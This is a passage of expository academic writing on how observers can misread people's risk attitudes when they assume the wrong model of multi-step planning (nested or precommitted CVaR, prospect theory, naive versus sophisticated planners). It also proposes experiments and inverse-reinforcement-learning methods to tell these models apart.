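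An observer who trusts the nested model may therefore infer that a planner's risk attitude has changed when her preferences are the same and she is only following a different rule. He estimates α = 0.5 from the first payment. If the naive CVaR planner then pays 40, he estimates α = 0.25 and concludes that the river made her more risk-averse. If the naive prospect-theory planner pays 15, he estimates α = 0.66, and she seems to have become less risk-averse. If the precommitted CVaR planner pays 10, he estimates α = 1, and she seems to have become risk-neutral.

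Traders who loosen their loss limits and gamblers who keep playing after losing behave more like the prospect-theory planner. However, this is only indirect evidence about the shopkeeper, who has no earlier loss to win back.

### A planner who foresees the payment

Suppose that moving the goods after the river rises costs 30. A shopkeeper who applies CVaR with α = 0.25 to the total would pay at most 10 for this when she plans at the start, so she plans not to move them. Once the river has risen, however, she would pay up to 40, so she moves them.

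A sophisticated planner knows this in advance. If she does nothing now, she expects to lose 30 with probability 0.1, and the CVaR of that loss is 0.1 × 30 / 0.25 = 12. She will therefore pay up to 12 at the start to avoid the problem, three times as much as when there was no escape. A naive planner with the same α will still pay only up to 4, because she expects to refuse the escape. A precommitted planner will also pay up to 4, and she does refuse the escape.

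An observer who assumes that the sophisticated planner is naive or precommitted has to attribute the payment of 12 to a stronger dislike of risk. He solves 1/α = 12 and gets α ≈ 0.083. Nested CVaR gives the correct value of 0.25 here, because once she is sure to buy the escape, the only uncertainty left is whether the river will rise. With a single uncertain step, nested CVaR and CVaR of the total are the same.

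The result depends on the price of the escape. The sophisticated planner in the table has α = 0.25 in every row.

| Price of escape | Most she pays at the start | α if the observer assumes naive or precommitted | α if the observer assumes nested CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 20 | 8 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| 30 | 12 | 0.083 | 0.25 |
| 50 | 4 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

At a price of 5, she wants to buy the escape both at the start and on arrival, so foresight makes no difference. At 50, she never buys it. Between 10 and 40, she foresees buying it but would rather not, so the option leaves her worse off as judged from the start. At 30, she would pay up to 8 to have the option removed. Nested CVaR gives the right α whenever she will buy the escape, but 0.5 when she won't. An observer who used it in all four situations would wrongly conclude that her attitude to risk had changed with the price.

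The wrong α also leads to wrong predictions. If the observer assumes a naive planner with α = 0.083, he expects her to pay as much as 100 once the river rises, because the flood then fills the worst 8.3 per cent of outcomes, but she pays no more than 40. If he assumes a precommitted planner with the same α, he expects her to pay no more than 12 in danger, but she pays 30.

Under prospect theory, foresight has the opposite effect on the plan. Suppose the shopkeeper has k = 0.77 and the escape costs 20. At the start she plans to buy it if the river rises, because her planned limit is 27, but when the time comes her limit is 15 and she will refuse. If she is naive, she expects to buy the escape and pays at most 20 × w(0.1), or about 3, to avoid the hazard. If she is sophisticated, she knows she will risk the flood instead, so she pays up to 4. She would also pay up to about 1 for a contract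 that forced her to buy the escape. An observer who assumes she is naive explains the payment of 4 by setting w(0.1) to 0.2, which gives k = 0.57 instead of 0.77. He again overestimates how far her attitude is from risk neutrality, although this time her later self is too relaxed rather than too cautious.

### Caution that looks like impatience

The person observing the shopkeeper knew that he was measuring an attitude to risk. But when people wait for a reward that something might prevent, an observer who makes the same kind of mistake can take their risk aversion for impatience.

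In *Catastrophe, Compounding & Consistency in Choice*, Gagne and Dayan (2021) consider a single reward that a person receives only if she survives a series of steps, each of which ends the process with probability 0.05. Under nested CVaR, she acts as if this probability were 0.05/α. With α = 0.1 it becomes 0.5, so a reward of 1 is worth 0.5 one step away, 0.25 two steps away and 0.125 three steps away. A risk-neutral person who discounted the future heavily enough would value the reward identically. An observer who knew the true probability but assumed risk neutrality would therefore conclude that she discounts the reward by about 47 per cent for each step of delay, even though she does not discount for delay at all.

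Precommitted CVaR gives a different pattern because the risk level α changes as she survives. Starting three steps from the reward with α = 0.3, she values it as if her chances of surviving the successive steps were about 0.83, 0.81 and 0.78. She planned from the start to become more cautious as she survived, but an observer who re-estimated her α at each step would find it falling from 0.30 to 0.26 and then 0.22, and might think that surviving had made her nervous.

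Probability weighting can also make a person with no preference about time appear to discount hyperbolically, that is, to be more impatient about the near future than about the distant future. Epper and Fehr-Duda assume that people regard any future payment as uncertain, even a promised one, because something may go wrong in the meantime. If the chance that nothing goes wrong is 0.8 in each period, Prelec's function with k = 0.5 gives a promised reward a weight of w(0.8) = 0.62 when it is one period away and w(0.64) = 0.51 when it is two periods away. The first period of delay therefore takes off 38 per cent of the value, while the second takes off only 18 per cent of what remains.

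The observer also misjudges her attitude to stated risks. Suppose she has a 10 per cent chance of the larger of two prizes, payable in two periods. If he overlooks her doubts about payment, he estimates the weight on that chance as w(0.1 × 0.64)/w(0.64), or 0.37. The weight would be 0.22 for an immediate payment, so she appears more willing to take risks when the payment is further away. The shopkeeper's planned payment in danger came from a ratio of the same form. Epper and Fehr-Duda also report that people's stated perceptions of future uncertainty are related to the survival probabilities estimated from their choices, which supports their explanation.

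### Caution that looks like slow learning

Gagne and Dayan found evidence of similar confusion in real choices. They reanalysed data from 792 people who had done the two-step task, a standard test of how people plan. Each person first chooses between two options, each of which usually leads to its own second stage but sometimes to the other option's. At the second stage, she chooses between two more options, each with a chance of paying a reward. These chances change slowly, so she has to keep learning.

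In most models of the task, people compare the average rewards they expect. In Gagne and Dayan's model, they also track the uncertainty of each estimate and rank the options by CVaR. Suppose a person thinks that a familiar option gives a reward with a probability between 0.45 and 0.55, and a less familiar one with a probability between 0.3 and 0.9, with every value in each range equally likely. The less familiar option has the higher mean, 0.6 against 0.5. But at α = 0.3 its CVaR is only 0.39, against 0.465 for the familiar option, so the person chooses the familiar one. With these ranges, anyone whose α is below 0.6 makes the same choice.

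A model that compares only means has to explain this behaviour by something other than risk aversion, such as a tendency to repeat the last choice or a low learning rate, which would mean the person has not yet noticed that the other option is better. Gagne and Dayan illustrated this with simulated agents. They made each agent choose option A six times and rewarded five of those choices. After that, B always gave a reward and A never did. All the agents had the same learning rate and no tendency to repeat choices, but the more risk-averse ones took longer to switch. An observer who ignored risk would have mistaken their risk aversion for slow learning or habit.

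On the human data, the CVaR model had an average BIC of 368.8, compared with 371.5 for the model based on means (a lower BIC means a better fit after penalising extra parameters). The CVaR model fitted better for 40.2 per cent of the 792 people, so its average gain for this minority, who seemed to dislike uncertainty, must have been larger than its average loss for the rest. Gagne and Dayan conclude that many participants were substantially risk-averse and that earlier analyses had described part of this as repetition.

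The evidence for the sample as a whole is modest. The difference of 2.7 is hardly larger than the 2.4 between Gagne and Dayan's mean-based model and an earlier version of it, a difference they describe as very small. The individual estimates are more reassuring. When Gagne and Dayan simulated choices from the fitted model and re-estimated its parameters, the recovered risk levels had a rank correlation of more than 0.74 with the original ones. The method can therefore rank people by risk aversion reasonably well if the model is right, which this test can't establish. The parameter for how quickly uncertainty grows was harder to recover, with a correlation of 0.53, because it hardly affects the choices of someone who is close to risk-neutral.

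The reanalysis provides no evidence about how people apply risk over time, because precommitted, fixed and nested CVaR gave equivalent results on these data. After the first choice, only one reward remains uncertain, so fixed and nested CVaR rank the second-stage options the same way and can differ only in the first choice. Gagne and Dayan acknowledge that the task was not designed to measure risk preferences or to distinguish the three variants. Later work by Sui, Dayan and Lloyd (2024) uses both precommitted and nested CVaR to model people's decisions in the Balloon Analogue Risk Task, where the same danger returns at every step. Each pump of a virtual balloon earns more money but may burst it.

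## Which observations can separate the models

Suppose a driver reaches the same junction every evening and chooses between a fast road that may be icy and a slower one that is always clear. She takes the fast road on about half the evenings. An observer who models her choice as depending only on the junction has to conclude that she is nearly indifferent between the roads or chooses erratically.

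She takes the fast road when she is running late. A precommitted CVaR planner would do this if she set a target arrival time when she left and could now meet it only on the fast road. An expected-utility maximiser might do it because she has a train to catch. A naive prospect-theory planner might have meant to take the clear road whatever happened, then seen the delay as a loss and gambled on the fast road to recover it. Only the prospect-theory planner changed her mind, and a record of her trips doesn't show what she had planned.

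If the observer adds the delay to the state, as Lazzati and Metelli's method does with past rewards, he can see that the past affects the choice but not why. He can still rule out nested CVaR and CVaR applied afresh at each step, because past losses don't affect the choice in either model.

The driver may also be learning how often the fast road ices over. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues study an observer who tries to infer rewards from someone who is still learning to act well (*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, 2026). They prove guarantees for some inference methods and show that no guarantee is possible in other cases.

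### A consistent explanation for almost any policy

Time consistency alone rules out little behaviour if the one-step risk measure can vary from state to state. Shapiro and Li (2026) show this in *Statistical robustness and time consistency in risk averse optimization*. They start with a policy that no other policy uniformly beats, and construct one-step measures under which it is optimal at every stage.

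The construction compares the given policy with each alternative. It finds the next states in which the alternative costs at least as much as the given policy, puts all the probability on those states, and scores the difference in cost. The new measure is the highest of these scores. The given policy then scores zero in every state, and no alternative scores less.

The shopkeeper has goods worth 100 in a cellar by the river. The river has risen, and she can pay 30 to move the goods or risk a flood. For either choice, the construction gives a measure under which that choice is time consistent. It justifies paying by putting all the probability on a flood, where not paying costs 70 more, and not paying by putting it all on a dry night, where paying costs 30 more.

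The formal assumption compares only the costs of the current step, so it is narrower than the phrase "uniformly better" suggests. If the shopkeeper pays 4 to move her goods before the river rises, that step costs her 4 more than waiting would, whichever state comes next. Waiting therefore counts as uniformly better, although her goods may be flooded later, and the theorem doesn't cover her policy. The theorem excludes many ordinary precautions for the same reason. If the mover bills her only at the end, the assumption holds, but the construction then gives moving and waiting the same score at the first step, so it doesn't explain why she moves the goods.

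Shapiro and Li acknowledge that their measures depend on the chosen policy and are not law-invariant. The measures also subtract the policy's own costs, so doubling every cost generally doesn't double the score. The measures describe one policy in one problem, and an observer can't use them to predict what the person would do in another problem.

Ordinary nested CVaR becomes almost as flexible if α can differ between states. Suppose the shopkeeper pays 4 at the start, with the same odds as before, and would pay x once the river has risen. For any x from 10 to 40, nested CVaR fits both payments with α = x/40 at the start and α = 10/x in danger. This range includes the precommitted CVaR planner from the earlier example, who pays 10 in danger, and the naive one, who pays 40. To make the nested model testable, the observer has to restrict α, for instance by requiring the same value in every state.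 He could also ask the shopkeeper at the start how much she wants to pay in danger. A nested planner names the amount she later pays, but the naive CVaR planner says 10 and pays 40.

### What unlimited data leave open

Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, work out what an observer could learn from unlimited data about a person with inconsistent preferences. Their theorems concern discounting, not risk. In their example, the person divides the value of a reward t steps away by 1 + t. Joining a gym costs her 1, exercising costs 16 one step later, and the benefits are worth 30 one step after that. At the start, joining and exercising is worth

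−1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1,

which is better than the zero from staying at home. Once she has joined, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, and she would rather go home. A resolute planner joins and exercises, a naive planner joins and goes home, and a sophisticated planner never joins.

Here the observer can tell the three types apart from one short record, but only because he knows the rewards. If he didn't, someone who joins and then goes home could also be a sophisticated planner who enjoys joining.

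Skalse and Abate assume that better actions are exponentially more likely and that every task ends within a limited number of steps. With unlimited data, an observer knows the exact probability of each action in each state, and can work out how much better the person judges one action to be than another in the same state at that moment. For naive and sophisticated planners, they prove that the observer can learn nothing more, because any two reward functions with the same differences between actions produce the same behaviour.

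Resolute planners are harder to analyse because they may act differently in the same state depending on how much time has passed. Skalse and Abate prove that naive and sophisticated planners always have a policy that depends only on the state, but that in some tasks resolute planners have none. A method that considers only policies of this kind can therefore rule out the resolute planner whatever the data.

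The gym example also shows why more data may not help. Suppose a second naive person gets 1 from joining, loses 1 by exercising and gains nothing afterwards. Like the first person, she values joining 1 more than staying at home, and exercising 1 less than going home. The two therefore choose each action with the same probability, however long the observer watches. But if he wants to advise them on what they would do without discounting the future, he should tell the first to exercise after joining, because −16 + 30 = 14, and the second to go home.

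Skalse and Abate prove that for any reward function, there is a second one that fits the observed behaviour equally well but implies different choices under another discount function. This holds in nearly every task where actions affect what happens next, provided the two discount functions give different weights to a reward one step away. If they differ only at longer delays, it holds in at least some tasks.

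No comparable theorem seems to exist for CVaR or prospect theory over several steps. Skalse and Abate leave prospect theory to future work, and *Eliciting Risk Aversion with Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Interactive Questioning* (Cheng, Coache and Jaimungal, 2023) describes the identifiability of coherent risk measures from behaviour as largely unresolved. The discounting proofs don't carry over automatically, because they concern models in which the value of a fixed plan is a weighted sum of its rewards, with weights that don't depend on the rewards. CVaR gives weight to an outcome only if it is among the worst.

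### Inferring the planner and the preferences together

An observer can treat the type of planner as another unknown. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) does this for people who discount the future hyperbolically. In its example, a person wants to eat at a vegetarian cafe, but the shortest route passes a doughnut shop that becomes tempting when she is close to it. A naive planner takes the shortest route and ends up in the shop, while a sophisticated planner takes a longer route to avoid it.

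Evans and colleagues assign prior probabilities to the person's tastes, beliefs, discount rate, tendency to make errors and planner type, then update them together from the routes she takes. The naive and sophisticated versions of their model differ only in how the planner predicts her later discounting. A naive planner assumes that her later self will discount rewards from today's point of view, while a sophisticated planner knows that she will discount them from the later date. A modeller could draw a similar distinction for CVaR. A naive planner would expect her later self to carry out the original plan, while a sophisticated planner would expect her later self to apply the same α again.

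In one test, the person goes to the doughnut shop on two of three trips and to the cafe on the other. The model gives a probability of 0.59 that she prefers the cafe. A model without time inconsistency would infer that she prefers doughnuts and treat one of the trips as an error.

A probability of 0.59 is not strong evidence, and it rises if the observer's prior makes large errors less likely. Even the longer route could instead mean that the person was heading for a noodle shop without knowing that it was closed.

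Evans and colleagues also asked 120 people to rate explanations for the routes, after showing them earlier trips that suggested a preference for the cafe. Participants gave the highest ratings to the explanation that the walker gave in to temptation on the short route and avoided it on the long one. The model's conclusions therefore resemble people's, but the walkers were invented and had no true preferences, so the resemblance doesn't show that either is correct.

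The longer route is informative because only a planner who expects to give in would accept the extra distance. The sure gain of 0.5 had the same role in the two-stage CVaR tree, since the naive and sophisticated planners acted identically without it.

### The gridworld as an experiment

Gagne and Dayan proposed their gridworld as a basis for future experiments. At α = 0.18, the first move in the top row distinguishes nested CVaR, which predicts a move toward the left exit, from the other two models. If the person then slips down to the second or third row, fixed CVaR predicts a turn to the left, while precommitted CVaR predicts that the person will keep going right. A person who never slips provides no evidence for distinguishing fixed from precommitted CVaR.

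Changing the starting position would give a sharper test. Gagne and Dayan note that a precommitted agent with α = 0.18 heads left if it starts in the bottom row. If it slips there from the top, it heads right, because the bottom row then belongs to the bad tail of the original problem. An agent with fixed CVaR heads left in both cases. An experimenter could compare a person's choices in the same cell after each start, provided the person treats each start as a new problem.

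An experimenter can't both estimate α and test the timing assumption from the gridworld alone, because someone who goes left immediately may use nested CVaR with α = 0.18 or one of the other models with a much lower α. The experimenter should therefore estimate α first from gambles with a single draw, where the models agree. The precommitted policy should also be recomputed by the target method, because the published one comes from the disputed CVaR decomposition. The published policies don't show what a naive planner would do, since the fixed CVaR program in fact describes a sophisticated planner.

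The main practical difficulty is teaching participants how often each move slips. If they misjudge the odds, the experimenter may mistake their error for a dislike of risk. The experimenter also has to give them enough money at the start to cover the loss of 15 for falling off the bottom, which may change what they regard as a loss.

### The same hazard in more steps

A simpler test changes only the number of stages in a risk. The experimenter asks what a person would pay to avoid a 1 per cent chance of losing 100 when a single draw decides the outcome, then asks again with the same overall chance split into two or three equally likely stages. The person makes no decisions between stages, so her planner type doesn't matter.

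Suppose the participant would pay 4 to avoid the single draw. If she evaluates the total using either CVaR or prospect theory, she pays 4 regardless of the number of stages. Under nested CVaR, she pays 16 for two stages and 64 for three. If she instead applies prospect theory working backward one stage at a time, she pays about 2.3 for two stages and 1.6 for three. The experimenter only needs to see whether the payment rises, falls or stays the same as stages are added, so he doesn't need a precise estimate of α.

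This test is quick, but people may multiply the probabilities wrongly. Someone who thinks that two 10 per cent chances make a 5 per cent chance will pay more for the two-stage version without using nested evaluation. The experimenter can state the combined probability, but this may encourage participants to ignore the stages, so he could state it to only half of them and check whether the effect persists. Experiments on reduction of compound lotteries have produced conflicting results on whether people treat staged risks differently, and this test might also help to settle that question.

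### Offers of a binding commitment

Only sophisticated planners with inconsistent preferences will pay for a contract that controls their later choice, so payment is evidence of sophistication. Refusal doesn't rule out any type, because even a sophisticated planner may refuse if she expects her later choice to match her plan.

The contract the shopkeeper wants can also reveal her evaluation rule. A sophisticated CVaR planner with α = 0.25 and a sophisticated prospect-theory planner with k = 0.77 would both pay 4 to avoid the hazard if there were no later choice. Now suppose the shopkeeper can move her goods when there is danger, at a cost of 20. The CVaR planner would pay up to 4 at the start to have that option removed, while the prospect-theory planner would pay about 1 for a contract that forced her to move them.

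Gagne and Dayan suggest letting gridworld participants buy insurance at the start against one or more downward slips, then comparing how much they pay with the moves they make. A time-consistent person who dislikes risk will also buy insurance, so buying it isn't by itself evidence of a commitment problem. A cleaner test would offer to restrict the person's later moves without changing the odds.

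The experimenter must be able to enforce the contract and needs a comparison group that receives a similar but non-binding offer. In the experiments by Heimer and colleagues, limits that people could ignore attracted about as many participants as binding ones. Without the comparison group, the experimenter might attribute participants' choices to foresight when they simply liked having a plan.

### Plans, forecasts and actions

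A person who breaks her plan is not a precommitted planner, but she may or may not have expected to break it. To find out, the experimenter can ask her before play begins what she would like to do at a later point and what she expects to do, then observe what she does.

In the two-stage tree with α = 0.1, the naive and sophisticated planners both want to go left at B but go right, and only the sophisticated planner expects to go right. The precommitted planner wants, expects and chooses to go left, while the nested planner wants, expects and chooses to go right.

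With the original odds, these answers separate the models only if α lies between 0.03 and 0.3, the range in which the preference changes on arrival at B. Only one in ten participants reaches B, so an experiment with 300 people would give about 30 useful observations. Raising the chance of reaching B to one half would give about 150, but the preference would then change only for α between 0.15 and 0.3, so the test would cover a narrower range of risk attitudes.

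People also need incentives to answer truthfully. Making a randomly chosen subset of plans binding gives them a reason to state what they want. Paying for accurate forecasts gives them a reason to report what they expect, but also a reason to make the forecast come true, so the payment should be small.

Repeating the game provides more data but may change the person being studied. In *From Time-inconsistency to Time-consistency for Optimal Stopping Problems*, Hu and Zhou (2024) describe how a naive planner could become sophisticated by watching herself. After each round, she assumes that her later selves will act as they did last time and chooses her best action accordingly. The last decision is already correct because nothing follows it. One round of observation corrects the decision before it, the next round corrects the one before that, and so on. With T periods, she acts like a sophisticated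 planner after at most T − 1 rounds, or four in Barberis's five-bet casino.

In Hu and Zhou's calculations with prospect theory, stronger probability weighting increases the number of rounds needed. They haven't shown that people learn this way. If people do, the experimenter could identify naive planners because their behaviour would change between rounds, while sophisticated planners would act the same throughout. But only the first round would show how a naive person behaves without this experience.

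### Choosing the next question

With a fixed list of questions, the experimenter wastes time on those for which every remaining model predicts the same answer. Cheng and colleagues instead choose each question based on earlier answers. They start with a finite list of candidate models, each combining a cost function with a risk measure, and offer the person two options with known odds. They then calculate her regret under each candidate, which is how much worse her choice was than the better option for someone with those preferences. They reduce the weight of candidates that imply large regrets.

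For example, suppose the experimenter wants to know whether a person's α is 0.2 or 0.5. One option loses 50 with probability 0.4, and the other loses 100 with probability 0.15. At α = 0.2 their CVaRs are 50 and 75, so she chooses the first. At α = 0.5 they are 40 and 30, so she chooses the second. If she chooses the first, her regret under α = 0.5 is 10, or 0.1 when losses are rescaled so that 100 becomes 1. With the learning rate of 4 that Cheng and colleagues use, the weight on α = 0.5 is multiplied by exp(−0.4), or about 0.67, so one mistaken answer doesn't eliminate α = 0.5 if it is the true value.

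Cheng and colleagues prove that some question separates any two candidates in their class, provided there are at least three different outcomes. With only two outcomes, everyone would choose the option with the smaller chance of the worse one, whatever their α. They also prove that random questions eventually identify the right candidate. In a simulation with 36 candidates, however, random questions took up to 5,000 rounds. Choosing questions on which the leading candidates disagreed was much faster.

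All of these agents were simulated and always gave the best answer for their preferences. *A Noise-Robust Elicit-to-Optimize Framework for Distortion Riskmetrics via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) allows for mistakes. Its candidate risk measures come from a broad family that includes CVaR. When the simulated agent chose correctly only 60 per cent of the time, the method needed about 100 rounds for a preliminary identification.

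The number of questions needed to separate two models depends heavily on how accurately the person answers. Suppose the models disagree on every question. If she is right 60 per cent of the time, each answer changes the odds between the models by a factor of 1.5. After 100 questions, she has given about 20 more right answers than wrong ones, so the odds are roughly 3,300 to 1. The York students changed their answers to repeated questions about as often as people who are right 80 per cent of the time would. At that accuracy, each answer changes the odds by a factor of 4, and ten questions give odds of roughly 4,100 to 1. Ten questions on which the models disagree could therefore be enough to separate them, if the person's mistakes are independent.

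The more serious limitation is that the list of candidates may omit the true preference. In their multi-step version, Cheng and colleagues assume nested evaluation for every candidate, so no number of answers could lead them to conclude that a person evaluates the total. In one simulation of the noise-robust framework, the true preference was missing and the probability of a similar but wrong candidate converged to 1, so certainty about one candidate doesn't show that the list was complete.

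The experimenter could add different timing rules to the list. A planner using nested CVaR with α = 0.5 and one using CVaR of the total with α = 0.25 would both pay up to 4 to remove the shopkeeper's two-stage hazard. If the same 1 per cent risk depended on a single draw, the nested planner would pay only 2, while the other would still pay 4. Offering to remove the single-draw risk for 3 therefore separates the two models in one question. The theorem by Cheng and colleagues doesn't guarantee that a separating question exists for every pair on such a mixed list.

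### Comparing the designs

| Observation | What it can separate | Main cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Choices in the same state after different histories | Precommitted CVaR from nested CVaR and from CVaR applied afresh | Many visits to the same state, and learning can look similar |
| Gridworld | Nested, fixed and precommitted CVaR | Training, a separate estimate of α, and few useful observations without a slip |
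| One hazard in more stages | Step-by-step evaluation from evaluation of the total | Cheap, but errors in combining probabilities can look like nesting |
| Offer of a binding contract | Sophisticated planners with a conflict from the other types | Enforcement and a comparison group with a non-binding offer |
| Plan, forecast and action | Naive, sophisticated and precommitted planners | Many participants never reach the later choice |
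| Adaptive questions | Any candidates on the list that disagree about some available question | Computation, and false certainty if the list omits the true model |

An experimenter could save money by using the cheap tests to decide who takes the expensive ones. Single-draw gambles would come first, to estimate each person's α, followed by a hazard divided into stages, to see whether the person evaluates it step by step. Only people whose α falls in the informative range would go on to the two-stage tree, where they would give a plan and a forecast. The results would then describe people with moderate risk aversion and might not apply to the most cautious participants.
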